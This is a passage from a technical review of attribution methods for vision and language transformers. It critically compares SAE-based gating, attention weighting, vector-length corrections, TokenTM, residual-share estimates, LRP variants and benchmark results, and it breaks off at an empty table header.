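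Despite the identity, the SAE still has one advantage, because the terms (w_k·g) f_k show which features raised or lowered a patch's score, whereas g·x is a single number. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) uses output gradients in a similar way to find the most influential SAE features in language models. The choice of features matters for such a ranking because the ranking keeps the features separate. It would also matter for gating if the formula treated the features differently before adding them, for instance by dropping negative terms. In the example, dropping them would raise the score from 1 to 2, and x̂ alone would no longer be enough to compute it.

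The features in the workshop version are also less sparse than the name "sparse autoencoder" suggests. In layers 2 to 4 of the X-ray model, an average patch activates between 1,036 and 1,401 features, more than the 768 components in the model's own vector for the patch. The endoscopy SAEs use about 740 to 830 features in most layers. According to the supplement, many features correspond to recognisable patterns, but with so many active at once, a patch's score seldom depends on only a few concepts.

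### What the ablations and the shuffled gates show

Šula also tested gates that use only the activations or only the gradients. The activation-only score, Σ_k f_k, is the same for every class. It matched or slightly exceeded plain TransMM, improving SaCo by 2% to 6% in most layers. The gradient-only score, Σ_k w_k·g, did no better than the activation-only score on most measures, and no better than plain TransMM in many layers. Šula concludes that the method needs both activations and gradients.

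These variants are weak competitors, however. Rearranging the gradient-only score in the same way gives

Σ_k w_k·g = g · Σ_k w_k

This is the dot product of the gradient with the sum of all the decoder's directions, a vector that is the same for every patch. Only 128 features are active in each patch, so more than 99% of the terms in the sum are for features that are absent. The poor results show that this number is uninformative, but another measure based on the gradient, such as its length, might still work.

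The one exception was endoscopy images, where the gradient-only gate had a higher SaCo than the full method. This contradicts the thesis's claim that the combined score is consistently better. It also suggests that gates with little connection to a patch's content can raise SaCo on this dataset. The shuffled gates are further evidence of this, since they raised SaCo from 0.504 to 0.567, about two fifths of the improvement from the real gates.

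The thesis presents the shuffled gates as a test of whether the features need to have meaning. Shuffling changes the reconstruction because each activation then multiplies the wrong direction, although the thesis states that it preserves the quality of the reconstruction and removes only the link between features and concepts. In the example, the eye feature's activation of 2 would multiply (0.6, 0.8), and the grass feature's activation of 1 would multiply (1, 0). The sum would be (2.2, 1.6) instead of (2.6, 0.8), and the score would change from 1 to −1. Preserving the reconstruction would require shuffling the encoder's outputs in the same way, but then the score would not change.

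The experiment therefore compares the product of the gradient and the patch's actual vector with the product of the gradient and a wrong vector. It shows that the gate needs accurate information about the patch, but a Direct gate would have that too. The shuffled gates are more useful as a control for the general effects of gating. They have the same normalisation and limits as the real gates, so they should cause a similar shift between attention and the residual path. On X-rays and ImageNet, they lowered SaCo and worsened pixel flipping, so such a shift is unlikely to explain the real gates' improvements.

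The comparison between real and shuffled gates also exaggerates the benefit of the real ones, because Šula chose the settings that worked best for the real gates and used them for both. A strong gate does more damage when it is wrong, and a weaker shuffled gate would have stayed closer to plain TransMM. On ImageNet, for instance, the real gates raised Faithfulness Correlation by 0.044 and the shuffled ones lowered it by 0.064, so more than half of the gap between them comes from the damage done by the shuffled gates.

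### Features that the gates suppress

To see which features drive the changes, Šula selected the 100 ImageNet images with the largest overall improvement. For the patches whose scores changed most, Šula identified the feature that contributed most to the change and named it after the patches that activate it most strongly.

One feature in layer 6 responds to human and animal faces, and the gates often reduced the scores of face patches in images of academic gowns and cloaks. Another responds to text and watermarks, and a feature in layer 9 responds to red textures, such as a blanket behind a hamper. Šula interprets these cases as the gates removing misleading content that appears alongside the object, and suggests that suppressing watermarks probably prevents the model from using the text as a shortcut.

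The gate cannot do that, because it changes only the explanation. If a classifier relied on a watermark, a faithful map would have to highlight it, just as it would have to highlight the snow in the husky example. Suppressing the watermark is correct only if it did not support the prediction. A negative product of activation and gradient is some evidence that it did not. But the examples come from the images that improved most, so they cannot show how often the gating is correct.

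The workshop version gives a similar explanation for a feature that responds to dog and wolf faces. According to its supplement, the gates suppress the feature moderately because a generic dog face does not distinguish one breed from another. But the gradient is of a single class's logit, so a feature that raised the logits of all dog breeds equally would still have a positive gradient for each breed. Its failure to distinguish breeds therefore does not explain the suppression.

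The effect depends heavily on the image. For example, a fur feature in layer 6 raised the scores of fur patches for Schipperkes and Border collies but lowered them for Pekinese. In an image of a giant panda, the gate suppressed the panda's fur, and the faithfulness scores got worse. Another feature in layer 6 responds to feathers and animal skin. It lowered patch scores in 96% of the cases in which it drove the change, and caused more failures than any other feature in that layer. In images of vultures and bald eagles, the gates erased the birds' texture and left only their outlines.

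Two properties of the gate could cause such failures, although the thesis tests neither. First, the gradient describes only small changes around the current activation. If a panda's fur is already so prominent that a little more would not raise the logit, the gradient can be zero or negative even though removing the fur would lower the logit. Second, the gate is centred on the median, so half of the patches must get a gate below 1. When an animal fills most of the picture, many of those patches show the animal.

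The names of the features are uncertain too. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* points out that attention mixes information from the whole image, so the patch where a feature is active may not be the one that activated it. Its method, CaFE, applies AttnLRP or integrated gradients to a feature's activation to find the patches responsible for it. For CLIP features, the resulting maps often differed from the activation maps and revealed context that the features depended on.

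This affects the gate as well as the names, because a gate in a late layer also scales content from elsewhere in the image. Šula cites evidence that features are local in early layers and less so in later ones, and suggests this as a reason for the variable results in layers 8 to 10. CaFE could help test this explanation by measuring how much of each feature's activation comes from its own patch. If locality matters, gating should help most where that share is high.

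Once the SAEs are trained, gating adds little computation. The backward pass that TransMM already needs also gives the gradient with respect to the patch vectors, and each gated layer requires one run of its SAE's encoder. Training the SAEs takes more computation, since each model and each gated layer needs its own.

### Weighting attention against the residual path

A gate can also act on the whole attention layer instead of on individual tokens. TransMM and rollout use a fixed balance between attention and the residual path. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation*, instead calculate the balance separately for each layer and input:

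R ← α·R + β·M̄·R, with β = 1 − α

Here M̄ is TransMM's matrix M with each row scaled to sum to one. This scaling removes information about how strongly the attention layer affects the output, which α and β are meant to restore. Let Y hold the token vectors that enter the attention layer, and Y′ the vectors that attention produces. The method multiplies each entry of Y and Y′ by its gradient and keeps the positive products, p and p′. The weight α is the average of p/(p + p′) over all tokens and components.

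All source tokens in a layer get the same weight, but that weight can change their ranking. The table applies the formula to the earlier two-patch model. Scaling the rows of M₁ gives [0, 0.67, 0.33] for CLS, [0, 0.25, 0.75] for patch one and [0, 0.5, 0.5] for patch two. The CLS row in the second layer is also [0, 0.67, 0.33], and both layers use the same α.

| α | CLS | Patch one | Patch two | Patch one's share of the patch total |
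|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 44% |

When α is high, most of the relevance that reaches the patches takes a single attention step. In this example, that favours patch one, because CLS attends more to it. When α is low, most of the relevance takes two steps, which favours patch two, because patch one took most of its content from patch two. Equal gates on all patches had the same kind of effect in TransMM. Huang and colleagues turn that effect into a quantity that their method estimates from the model.

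The estimate of α would tend to be too high. Y reaches the output through both the residual path and the attention layer, so the ordinary gradient with respect to Y covers both, but the formula compares this combined effect with the effect of attention alone. LRP's rule for additions avoids the problem by using the gradient at the sum Y + Y′ for both terms. The paper's formulas are also inconsistent, because the version for models that combine images and text omits the step that keeps only positive products. Without that step, α can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

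Huang and colleagues tested the method on a model that answers questions about images by passing the outputs of CLIP's image and text encoders through a small additional transformer. Their version with eight self-attention layers scored 65.1% on the test questions, compared with 72.5% for LXMERT. They then removed words or image patches for 10,000 questions, starting with either the most or the least relevant.

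In an ablation that Huang and colleagues ran only on words, the calculated weights gave better curves than α = β = 0.5 in both directions. This is the most direct evidence for the method, since nothing else changed. The method also beat rollout when they removed image patches and TransMM when they removed words, but they do not claim an advantage over TransMM on image patches. They present the results as curves without giving the areas, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

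They also tried using weights to combine the maps for the individual words of an image caption into one map. Each word's weight was the drop in a caption-quality score when they removed that word. The result was not significantly better than a plain average of the maps.

### Weights from the gradient of the query

*GradToken* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that the CLS token's attention weights are the same for every class. If an image shows a dog and a cat, the CLS token may attend to both, and its query contains no separate part for either animal. GradToken therefore replaces the query with its gradient, which measures how the chosen class's score would change if the query changed. It compares this gradient with each patch's key and gives high relevance to patches whose keys are similar to it. It then refines the resulting map with attention matrices from lower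 layers.

The chain rule shows what the comparison measures. If b_j is the gradient of the class score with respect to the CLS token's attention logit for token j, and k_j is that token's key, the gradient with respect to the query is

∂f/∂q = (1/√d) Σ_j b_j k_j

Here d is again the length of a key. A token has a positive b_j if more attention to it would raise the class score, so the gradient points towards the keys of tokens with positive b_j and away from the keys of tokens with negative b_j.

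In the earlier attention head with values of 2 and 4 and weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the logit gradients are −0.375 and 0.375. Suppose the keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The gradient with respect to the query is then (−0.375, 0.375), apart from the factor 1/√d, so its dot products with the keys are −0.375 and 0.375. The second token ranks above the first, although it receives only a third as much attention. Leave-one-out gave the same ranking, but CP-LRP and AttnLRP did not.

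This agreement arises because removing a token shifts attention to the others, and the gradient through the softmax describes the same kind of shift. But GradToken's relevance measures sensitivity and does not divide the output into contributions. It also depends on a patch's key but not its value, so two patches with the same key get the same relevance from this comparison in a given head, even if one's value raises the class score and the other's lowers it.

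Redundant evidence also causes self-repair, which GIM tries to correct. If all the patches that receive attention carry the same information, every b_j is close to zero. The query's gradient then contains little information about these patches, even if the prediction depends on them completely.

Cheng and colleagues tested GradToken by comparing its maps with object outlines in two datasets, ImageNet-Segmentation and PASCAL VOC, and by removing patches from ImageNet images. They report that it was more accurate and reliable than existing methods. The outlines test its main purpose well, because a map that highlights both animals cannot match the outline of only one, but only the removal tests provide evidence about its faithfulness.

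## Weights set without gradients

A gate can also be computed from the forward pass alone, for example from the length of a token's vector, or fixed in advance as a constant or a mask. Such gates avoid the gradient's errors at the softmax and LayerNorm, but most of them are the same whichever output the attribution is supposed to explain.

### The length of the value vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, multiply each attention weight by the length of the vector that it scales. Let f(x_j) be source token j's vector after the head's value and output matrices. The head adds up the terms A_ij f(x_j), and the length of each term is

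‖A_ij f(x_j)‖ = A_ij ‖f(x_j)‖

Within one head, this is a gate that multiplies column j of the attention matrix by ‖f(x_j)‖. For a whole layer, the method adds the heads' vectors for each pair of tokens before taking the norm, so opposing heads can cancel. The correction then depends on the receiving token as well as the source.

Suppose one token has an attention weight of 0.8 and the vector (0.3, 0.4), and another has a weight of 0.2 and the vector (3, −4). The vectors have lengths of 0.5 and 5, so the weighted lengths are 0.4 and 1.0. The second token ranks first by weighted length, although its attention weight is a quarter of the first token's.

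In BERT, the correction mainly affects a few kinds of token. Across 992 Wikipedia passages, the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator token that marks the end of a passage, −0.34 for the CLS token and −0.25 for commas and periods. These tokens often get a lot of attention but have short vectors, so they add little. For all other tokens the correlation was only −0.06. Rarer words also tended to have longer vectors (correlation 0.75), but attention weight hardly depended on word frequency (0.06).

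Kobayashi and colleagues compared attention weights with weighted vector lengths in a German-to-English translation model. For each measure, they matched each English word to the German word with the largest value. In the best layer, using lengths reduced the error against human word alignments from 29.8% to 25.0%. Because those alignments only record which words correspond, the lower error doesn't show that lengths identify the words the model relied on.

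A second application gave mixed results. *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features* (Ogasa and Arase, 2025) trained a classifier to find unsupported words in generated text from patterns in a Llama model's attention. Gating the columns by vector length lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 56.3 to 55.6 on question answering and from 55.3 to 55.2 on descriptions of structured data, but raised it from 42.7 to 44.5 on summaries.

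### Why every class gets the same correction

The length of a vector does not depend on the class. The table continues the two-token example with three classes. Class A's logit rises along the first component, class B's along the second, and class C's along the direction (0.8, 0.6).

| Quantity | Token one | Token two |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Weighted length | 0.40 | 1.00 |
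| Contribution to class A | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Contribution to class B | 0.32 | −0.80 |
| Contribution to class C | 0.38 | 0.00 |

The weighted lengths rank the tokens correctly for class A. For class B, they don't show that token two counts against the class, and for class C, they rank a token with no effect first. A vector's contribution along any direction of length one can't exceed the vector's length, so a token with a short vector adds little for every class. A token with a long vector may still add nothing for a particular class.

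Combining the gate with a class-specific matrix, such as TransMM's, does not remove this limit. If a patch scores 0.6 for "dog" and 0.2 for "cat" in a one-layer model, a gate of 2 changes the scores to 1.2 and 0.4, so the "dog" score is still three times the "cat" score. Šula's activation-only gates have the same limit.

The combination also counts length twice, because TransMM's gradient measures a component of f(x_j) and so already grows with the vector's length. For class A, attention times gradient gives the correct 0.24 and 0.60. Also multiplying by the lengths gives 0.12 and 3.0, which raises the ratio between the tokens from 2.5 to 25.

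### TokenTM

Wu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Token Transformation Matters*, use both length and direction in their method for vision transformers, TokenTM. Let x_j be a token's vector before a transformation and x̃_j the vector after it. In an attention head, the transformation consists of the value and output matrices. The token's weight is

w_j = (‖x̃_j‖ / ‖x_j‖) · exp(cos(x_j, x̃_j)) / Σ_k exp(cos(x_k, x̃_k))

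The first factor measures how much the vector grew or shrank. The second is larger for tokens that kept their direction, and it sums to one over all tokens. Suppose one token has an attention weight of 0.8, and its vector halves in length and keeps its direction. Another has a weight of 0.2, and its vector doubles in length and turns by 90 degrees. Multiplying each weight by its length ratio gives 0.4 for both tokens. The direction factors are 0.73 and 0.27, so the final values are 0.29 and 0.11.

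With these weights on the diagonal of a matrix W, the matrices for an attention layer and a feed-forward network are

U_attention = I + E_h[(∇A)⁺ ⊙ (A·W)]
U_feed-forward = I + W

TokenTM multiplies these matrices across all layers, starting from a diagonal matrix of the input vectors' lengths, and takes the CLS row of the result. The method does use gradients, since ∇A is the gradient of the class probability with respect to the attention weights. ∇A is the only part that depends on the class, so the token weights, feed-forward matrices and starting lengths are the same for every class.

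One objection to the direction factor is that the new vector can raise a class score whether or not it points in the token's old direction. A head that turned a fur pattern into evidence for "dog" might change the vector's direction completely, and TokenTM would then reduce the token's weight. Another objection is that the factor shrinks as the number of tokens grows. With 196 patches and a CLS token, its average is 1/197, so the published formula weakens attention by a factor of about 200 relative to the residual path. This alone can change the ranking, as a uniform gate can.

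The ablation on ImageNet with ViT-B separates the effect of the token weights from that of the multiplication across layers. The first two columns of results give the area under the accuracy curve as pixels are removed.

| Version | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Overlap with object outlines (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No multiplication across layers | 44.92 | 31.95 | 33.42 |
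| Multiplication, no token weights | 55.25 | 16.98 | 58.34 |
| With length ratio | 55.03 | 16.28 | 59.59 |
| With length ratio and direction | 55.42 | 16.18 | 60.29 |

The second row is TransMM up to a constant factor, except that it uses the gradient of a probability instead of a logit. Multiplying across layers improves the two areas by 10.3 and 15.0 points, and the token weights improve them by only another 0.2 and 0.8 points.

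TokenTM's gain over TransMM varies with the dataset. On ImageNet with the DeiT model, TokenTM improved the two areas from 57.53 to 58.12 and from 15.88 to 15.75. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, it improved them from 52.14 to 54.78 and from 17.52 to 16.07.

Wu and colleagues also made maps for the correct class instead of the predicted one. On ImageNet, this raised the area for the least relevant pixels by 1.32 points for TransMM and 1.24 for TokenTM, so the token weights did not make the maps more specific to the class.

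### The share of the residual path

Rollout assumes that attention and the residual path each supply half of every token's new vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured the split. They divided each vector that leaves the attention part, after LayerNorm, into a piece c_i from other tokens and a piece s_i from the token itself, and calculated

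r_i = ‖c_i‖ / (‖c_i‖ + ‖s_i‖)

The measured ratio averaged 18.8% in BERT-base and 16.2% in RoBERTa-base. Rollout's assumption implies 48.6% and 47.9%, slightly under half because tokens also attend to themselves. The measured ratio ranged from 1.3% to 61.3% in BERT-base, so no constant fits every token and layer.

The difference compounds with depth. After 12 layers, 0.02% of a token's content has stayed in place throughout if the token keeps half at each layer, compared with about 8% if it keeps 81.2%. The share a token keeps can also change the ranking of the source tokens, as it did in the two-patch example for Huang and colleagues' method.

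*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) compared different shares in rollout on BERT classifiers. The table shows rank correlations with scores based on gradient times input.

| Weights on source tokens | Residual share | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | None | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention | Half | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention | Measured | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
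| Vector lengths | None | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Vector lengths | Half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths | Measured | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

With raw attention weights, adding a share of one half made almost no difference on two datasets and lowered the correlation on film reviews. Using the measured share improved the correlation on all three datasets, as did using vector lengths. The corrections can also interact badly. When Modarressi and colleagues added only the first of each layer's two LayerNorms to the last row, the correlations fell to between −0.21 and 0.08, but they rose to between 0.72 and 0.78 with both LayerNorms.

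These results show agreement with another attribution method, which has its own problems in BERT because of LayerNorm. They do not show what happens when the highest-scoring words are removed. The closest removal test is Huang and colleagues' comparison of calculated shares with a share of one half, but those calculated shares come from gradients.

*A Spitting Image* (Aasan, Kolbjørnsen and colleagues, 2024) uses a different constant for its vision transformers, giving attention a weight of 0.9 and the residual path 0.1. The researchers chose these weights partly to emphasise attention and partly to account for two training techniques that change how strongly each layer acts. They report no comparison with other values, so it is unclear whether a residual weight of 0.1 describes these models better than one half. The residual weight measured in BERT is much higher, at roughly 0.8, though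 vision transformers may differ.

### Leaving out early layers

Leaving out a layer amounts to giving all its tokens a gate of zero. FocusViT chooses its first layer on validation images, whereas Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, always start halfway up the network. If a method produces an attribution a(f_l, x_l) for the part of the network from layer l upward, with the vectors x_l as its input, SkipPLUS adds up the results:

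score = Σ_{l=m}^{L−1} a(f_l, x_l), with m = L/2 rounded up

A related version, PLUS, starts the sum at the first layer. Both replace rollout's multiplication with addition, because products of many small numbers can shrink to nearly zero. On one vision transformer, rollout reduced the maps of a method called ALTI almost entirely to zeros, and the resulting maps did worse than random scores.

SkipPLUS helped most with DecompX, which splits each vector into parts from different tokens and follows the parts up to the class score. DecompX is therefore specific to a class, unlike a gate based on length, and it uses no gradients. Combined with SkipPLUS, it led the comparison on three image models in every deletion, insertion and outline test except insertion on EVA Large, the largest of the three. The results appear as charts, so the size of the gains is hard to state.

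Skipping did not help every method. In the final comparison, which used the best version of each method, GlobEnc and two others kept all their layers. Wu and colleagues found that TokenTM's results improved steadily as they included more layers, from 3 to 12, but they always started at the first layer and left out later ones, so their experiment does not test skipping early layers.

Starting halfway up the network also means that the scores belong to positions in a middle layer, where the tokens have already mixed. If each of BERT-base's first six layers drew 18.8% of a position's vector from other positions, about 29% of the vector would have stayed at that position since the input. A method that skips those layers would credit the rest to the wrong words. Mehri and colleagues tested only image models and left text for future work.

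### Masking tokens

A mask sets the gate to zero for chosen tokens, such as separators. The measurements in BERT partly support masking separators, since their vectors are short. Kobayashi and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that changing the attention to separators barely affects BERT's predictions of hidden words. A gate based on vector length has a similar effect without anyone having to choose which tokens to mask.

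Masking every token that gets a lot of attention is harder to justify. For ordinary words, BERT's attention weights were almost unrelated to vector length, so a large weight often accompanies a substantial contribution. A mask based on attention alone would remove these words along with the separators.

A separator can affect a head's output even if its value vector is zero. Suppose a head gives the separator a weight of 0.9 and two words weights of 0.06 and 0.04. The separator keeps the head's output small. If it is deleted and the words' weights keep the same proportions, they rise tenfold, to 0.6 and 0.4. Leave-one-out could therefore give the separator a large score. A mask gives it a score of zero, which correctly reflects its content but omits its effect on the other weights.

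There appears to be no published removal test that isolates the effect of masking special or high-attention tokens in TransMM or LRP.

### Changing the model instead of the explanation

The same gates can also multiply the tokens' vectors while the model runs. In the small attention head, gates of 0.5 and 2 would then raise the actual output from 2.5 to 2.75. This changes the model's computation, so one can measure whether its answers improve. Gates that act only on the explanation leave the answers unchanged, so they can't be tested this way.

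*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) presents LIME, a method for models that answer questions about images or sounds. These models sometimes describe objects that are not there, apparently because they rely too much on text. LIME adds small adjustments to the keys and values in every layer, which is more flexible than multiplying each token by one number. It finds these adjustments with gradients, unlike the fixed gates, which are set without them.

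For each new word, LIME calculates AttnLRP scores and turns them into shares s_i with a softmax. It then takes a few optimisation steps, usually seven, to reduce

−(1/|P|) Σ_{i∈P} log s_i + λ·KL

P is the set of image or sound tokens, and |P| is their number. The first term pushes relevance towards these tokens. KL measures how far the next-word probabilities have moved from the originals, and λ sets the penalty for moving them. LIME discards the adjustments after each word.

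LIME raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 79.8% to 87.9% on yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. In longer descriptions, the share of sentences that mentioned an absent object fell from 52% to 42.7%. The share of real objects it mentioned also fell, from 75.2% to 72%, so part of this improvement may come from naming fewer objects. On Qwen2.5-VL, errors fell from 25.6% to 21.2%, while the share of real objects mentioned rose slightly.

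Allouche and Keshet then varied which tokens gained or lost relevance, using only questions about objects that were present.

| Tokens targeted | Relevance pushed | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.24 |
| Random tokens | Up | 83.35 |
| All image tokens | Up | 90.44 |
| All image tokens | Down | 82.65 |
| Tokens showing the object | Up | 92.12 |
| Tokens showing the object | Down | 79.82 |

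The random control shows that an arbitrary adjustment of the same kind does not help. The correct answer to all these questions is yes, so a general bias towards "yes" would also raise accuracy. That explanation is unlikely, because accuracy also rose in the first experiment, which included absent objects.

Allouche and Keshet argue that because LRP conserves total relevance, LIME can only move it between tokens. AttnLRP does not strictly conserve the total, since it leaves part of the relevance with constant terms. The accuracy results do not depend on this argument.

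In LLaVA, the image's share of the relevance rose from 10% to 17% with LIME. The 17% describes the adjusted model and does not mean that the 10% was wrong for the original. If the original model largely ignored the image, a gate that raised the image tokens' scores only in the explanation would hide that fault without correcting the model's wrong answers.

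## How the methods compare across models and tasks

Most comparisons so far come from researchers who proposed one of the methods they compared. Nishankar and colleagues proposed none of the 13 methods in their August 2026 benchmark, although they developed HiLRP, which they left out. They applied six gradient methods, two versions of Grad-CAM, rollout, AttnLRP and three perturbation methods to eight image classifiers. The classifiers are the convolutional network ResNet-50, ViT-B and six newer designs that, for example, restrict attention to windows or replace the softmax with a linear formula that needs less computation. The researchers used every method to explain the predicted class on the same 1,000 ImageNet images.

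One study tested whether the ranking of methods carries over between models by ranking them on each model according to how often the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the object. The rank correlation between two models averaged 0.35, and it was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, which uses linear attention. Grad-CAM hit the box in 98% of images on ResNet-50 and 93% on ViT-B, but in 55% on EfficientViT-B2. That is below the 61% for a random point, which is high because the boxes are large and usually central.

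The ranking changes again under a stricter measure of location, the share of the total score that lies inside the object's exact outline. Nishankar and colleagues found that no method exceeded 60% on this measure. Grad-CAM fell from a perfect score to 51% on the windowed transformer Swin-B. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when one adds noise to the image, matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight models.

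Rollout and AttnLRP appear only in the results for ViT-B, because Rollout needs a CLS token that attends to all patches and AttnLRP's software has no rules for the newer kinds of attention. The table compares them with two gradient-based methods and two perturbation methods, occlusion and RISE. Occlusion slides a blank square over the image and records how far the output drops, while RISE averages many random masks, weighted by the model's output. Instability measures how much the map changes after a small change to the image. The faithfulness estimate is a correlation between the scores and the changes in output when the tester hides successive groups of input values.

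| Method on ViT-B | Top pixel in box (higher is better) | Instability (lower is better) | Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | Time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.64 | 3.29 | −0.083 | 22 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 1.94 | 0.013 | 27 |
| Rollout | 0.64 | 0.09 | −0.120 | 41 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 0.93 | −0.025 | 57 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.089 | 670 |
| Occlusion | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.079 | 11,011 |

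(The times are averages over all eight models, except for rollout and AttnLRP.)

Rollout is the most stable method and has the worst faithfulness estimate. Its maps are nearly flat, and a method that gave every patch the same score would be perfectly stable. But the benchmark's evidence on faithfulness is weak, because the 11 methods that run on all eight models did not differ significantly on the faithfulness estimate (p = 0.055 after correction for multiple tests) or on Faithfulness Correlation (p = 0.57).

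### Plain gradients, corrected gradients and patched activations

AttnLRP beats gradient times input on all three quality measures in the table. Results from a much larger set of models support the same ranking for a close relative of LRP. *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method, CAAP, with nine others on 14 vision transformers. One of the nine sums gradient times input over several layers, and another does the same with LibraGrad's corrections, which treat attention as CP-LRP does.

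CAAP is a perturbation method that changes the model's internal vectors instead of its input. It starts with a run on a blank white image. For each patch, it replaces the vectors of the surrounding 3×3 block with those from a run on the real image, in the first two thirds of the layers. The CLS token then attends to this mixture, and the resulting class score becomes the patch's score. If two patches each contain enough evidence for the class, both can score highly, unlike in leave-one-out. However, the inserted vectors already include content from other patches, so the score doesn't depend only on the patch's own pixels.

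The table shows the insertion area minus the deletion area on ImageNet, in percentage points, for the base (B) and large (L) versions of three models.

| Method | ViT-B | ViT-L | CLIP-B | CLIP-L | DeiT3-B | DeiT3-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | −4.9 | −11.6 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 7.0 | −5.5 |
| TransLRP | 21.2 | 14.8 | 23.5 | 22.2 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 15.2 | 21.4 | −2.5 | 26.5 | 32.1 | 30.4 |
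| Gradient times input, summed | 5.5 | −5.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| The same with LibraGrad | 27.9 | 19.2 | 27.6 | 31.0 | 34.2 | 35.8 |
| CAAP | 32.2 | 30.8 | 35.3 | 41.5 | 34.7 | 33.3 |

LibraGrad's corrections improved the result on all 14 models. Two of LibraGrad's creators also worked on this study, but they had little reason to favour it over CAAP. TransLRP beat rollout on 13 of the 14 models, but Jo and colleagues had found it worse than rollout on deletion for ViT-Large, so this ranking can depend on the model version or the details of the test.

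The ranking between TransLRP and Grad-CAM is less consistent. TransLRP does better than Grad-CAM on the base versions of ViT and CLIP but worse on the large versions, although both sizes have the same basic design.

The ranking of simple perturbation methods also depends on the architecture. Izadi and colleagues also scored each patch by pasting a 3×3 block of pixels into a blank image, or by removing the block from the real one. On CLIP-L, pasting gave 31.5 points and removing gave 12.0. On ResNet-50, pasting gave 33.5 and removing gave 47.5, close to CAAP's 49.2. (The CLIP-L figure for pasting is the difference between the two published areas, which does not match the published difference.) Pasting scored higher on all four transformers in this test, and removing scored higher on all four convolutional networks. Patching activations therefore improves on simple removal by much more on transformers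 than on convolutional networks.

### Different LRP rules for different models

In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) compared attribution methods on models that read the activity of genes in a single cell. Cell2Sentence is a language model that receives gene names sorted by activity, and scGPT is an encoder that receives each gene's name and activity level. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the models' final vectors to predict cell type, and explained the classifier's logit. They tested the explanations by removing genes and measuring the area between the two removal curves, as Achtibat and colleagues did.

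| Method (higher is better) | Cell2Sentence, Pythia-410M | Cell2Sentence, Gemma2-2B | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, attention weights constant | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| LRP, AttnLRP's attention rules | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Gradient times input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Rollout | 0.017 | −0.002 | 0.885 |
| Random scores | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

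LRP performs best on all three models with either treatment of attention. Rezaei Jafari previously helped develop an LRP method for another architecture, so the comparison is not neutral, but LRP's lead over gradient times input is large. Integrated gradients comes close to LRP on Pythia but does worse than random scores on scGPT.

Which of the two treatments of attention works better depends on the model. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues therefore chose AttnLRP's rules for Pythia and scGPT and constant attention weights for Gemma2. For Gemma2, they also halved relevance at products in the feed-forward networks. The earlier comparisons of CP-LRP and AttnLRP on language models did not combine constant weights with this halving. If both Gemma2 versions halved relevance at these products, the advantage of constant weights comes from the treatment of attention alone.

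These differences are only 4% to 15%, and the results include no uncertainty estimates. The choice of rule hardly mattered in another experiment, which added a small transformer to scGPT to predict how a cell responds when one gene is disturbed. After the rule was switched in the added transformer, the new gene rankings correlated with the originals at 0.999 when each cell was explained by its own genes, and at 0.946 when genes from other cells were included.

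### Rollout and AttnLRP on vision-language models

Rollout does poorly on the image classifiers and is close to random on both versions of Cell2Sentence. It is more competitive in *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests models that are given an image, write out their reasoning and then answer a question. In such a model, an image patch can affect the answer indirectly by influencing an earlier word that later words depend on.

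Their method, VTRACE, measures how strongly each token's value vectors push in the direction of a later token's attention update. It first subtracts the average value vector of all image tokens or all text tokens, so that only what distinguishes a token counts. After averaging over layers and scaling the largest entry to 1, it has a matrix W of direct effects between tokens. It then adds up all the paths:

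R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

Here γ sets the weight of longer paths. The sum is finite because a token can only affect later ones. Suppose a patch has a direct effect of 0.05 on the answer and an effect of 0.3 on a reasoning word, and that word has an effect of 0.5 on the answer. With γ = 1, the patch's total effect is 0.05 + 0.3·0.5 = 0.20. Rollout also multiplies matrices, but its steps go from layer to layer, while the steps here go from one token to a later one.

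As its last step, VTRACE multiplies all image scores by the same number, or gate. It sets the gate by masking the image, the question, and both together, and measuring how much less likely the original response becomes in each case. The gate makes image and text scores comparable without changing how the image patches rank against each other.

The researchers tested eight methods by restoring or removing input tokens in up to 20 steps and measuring the probability of the original response. The table averages the results over three benchmarks (MMStar, MathVerse and VisualPuzzles). Each cell shows the insertion score (higher is better), then the deletion score (lower is better).

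| Model and tokens ranked | Rollout | AttnLRP | VTRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
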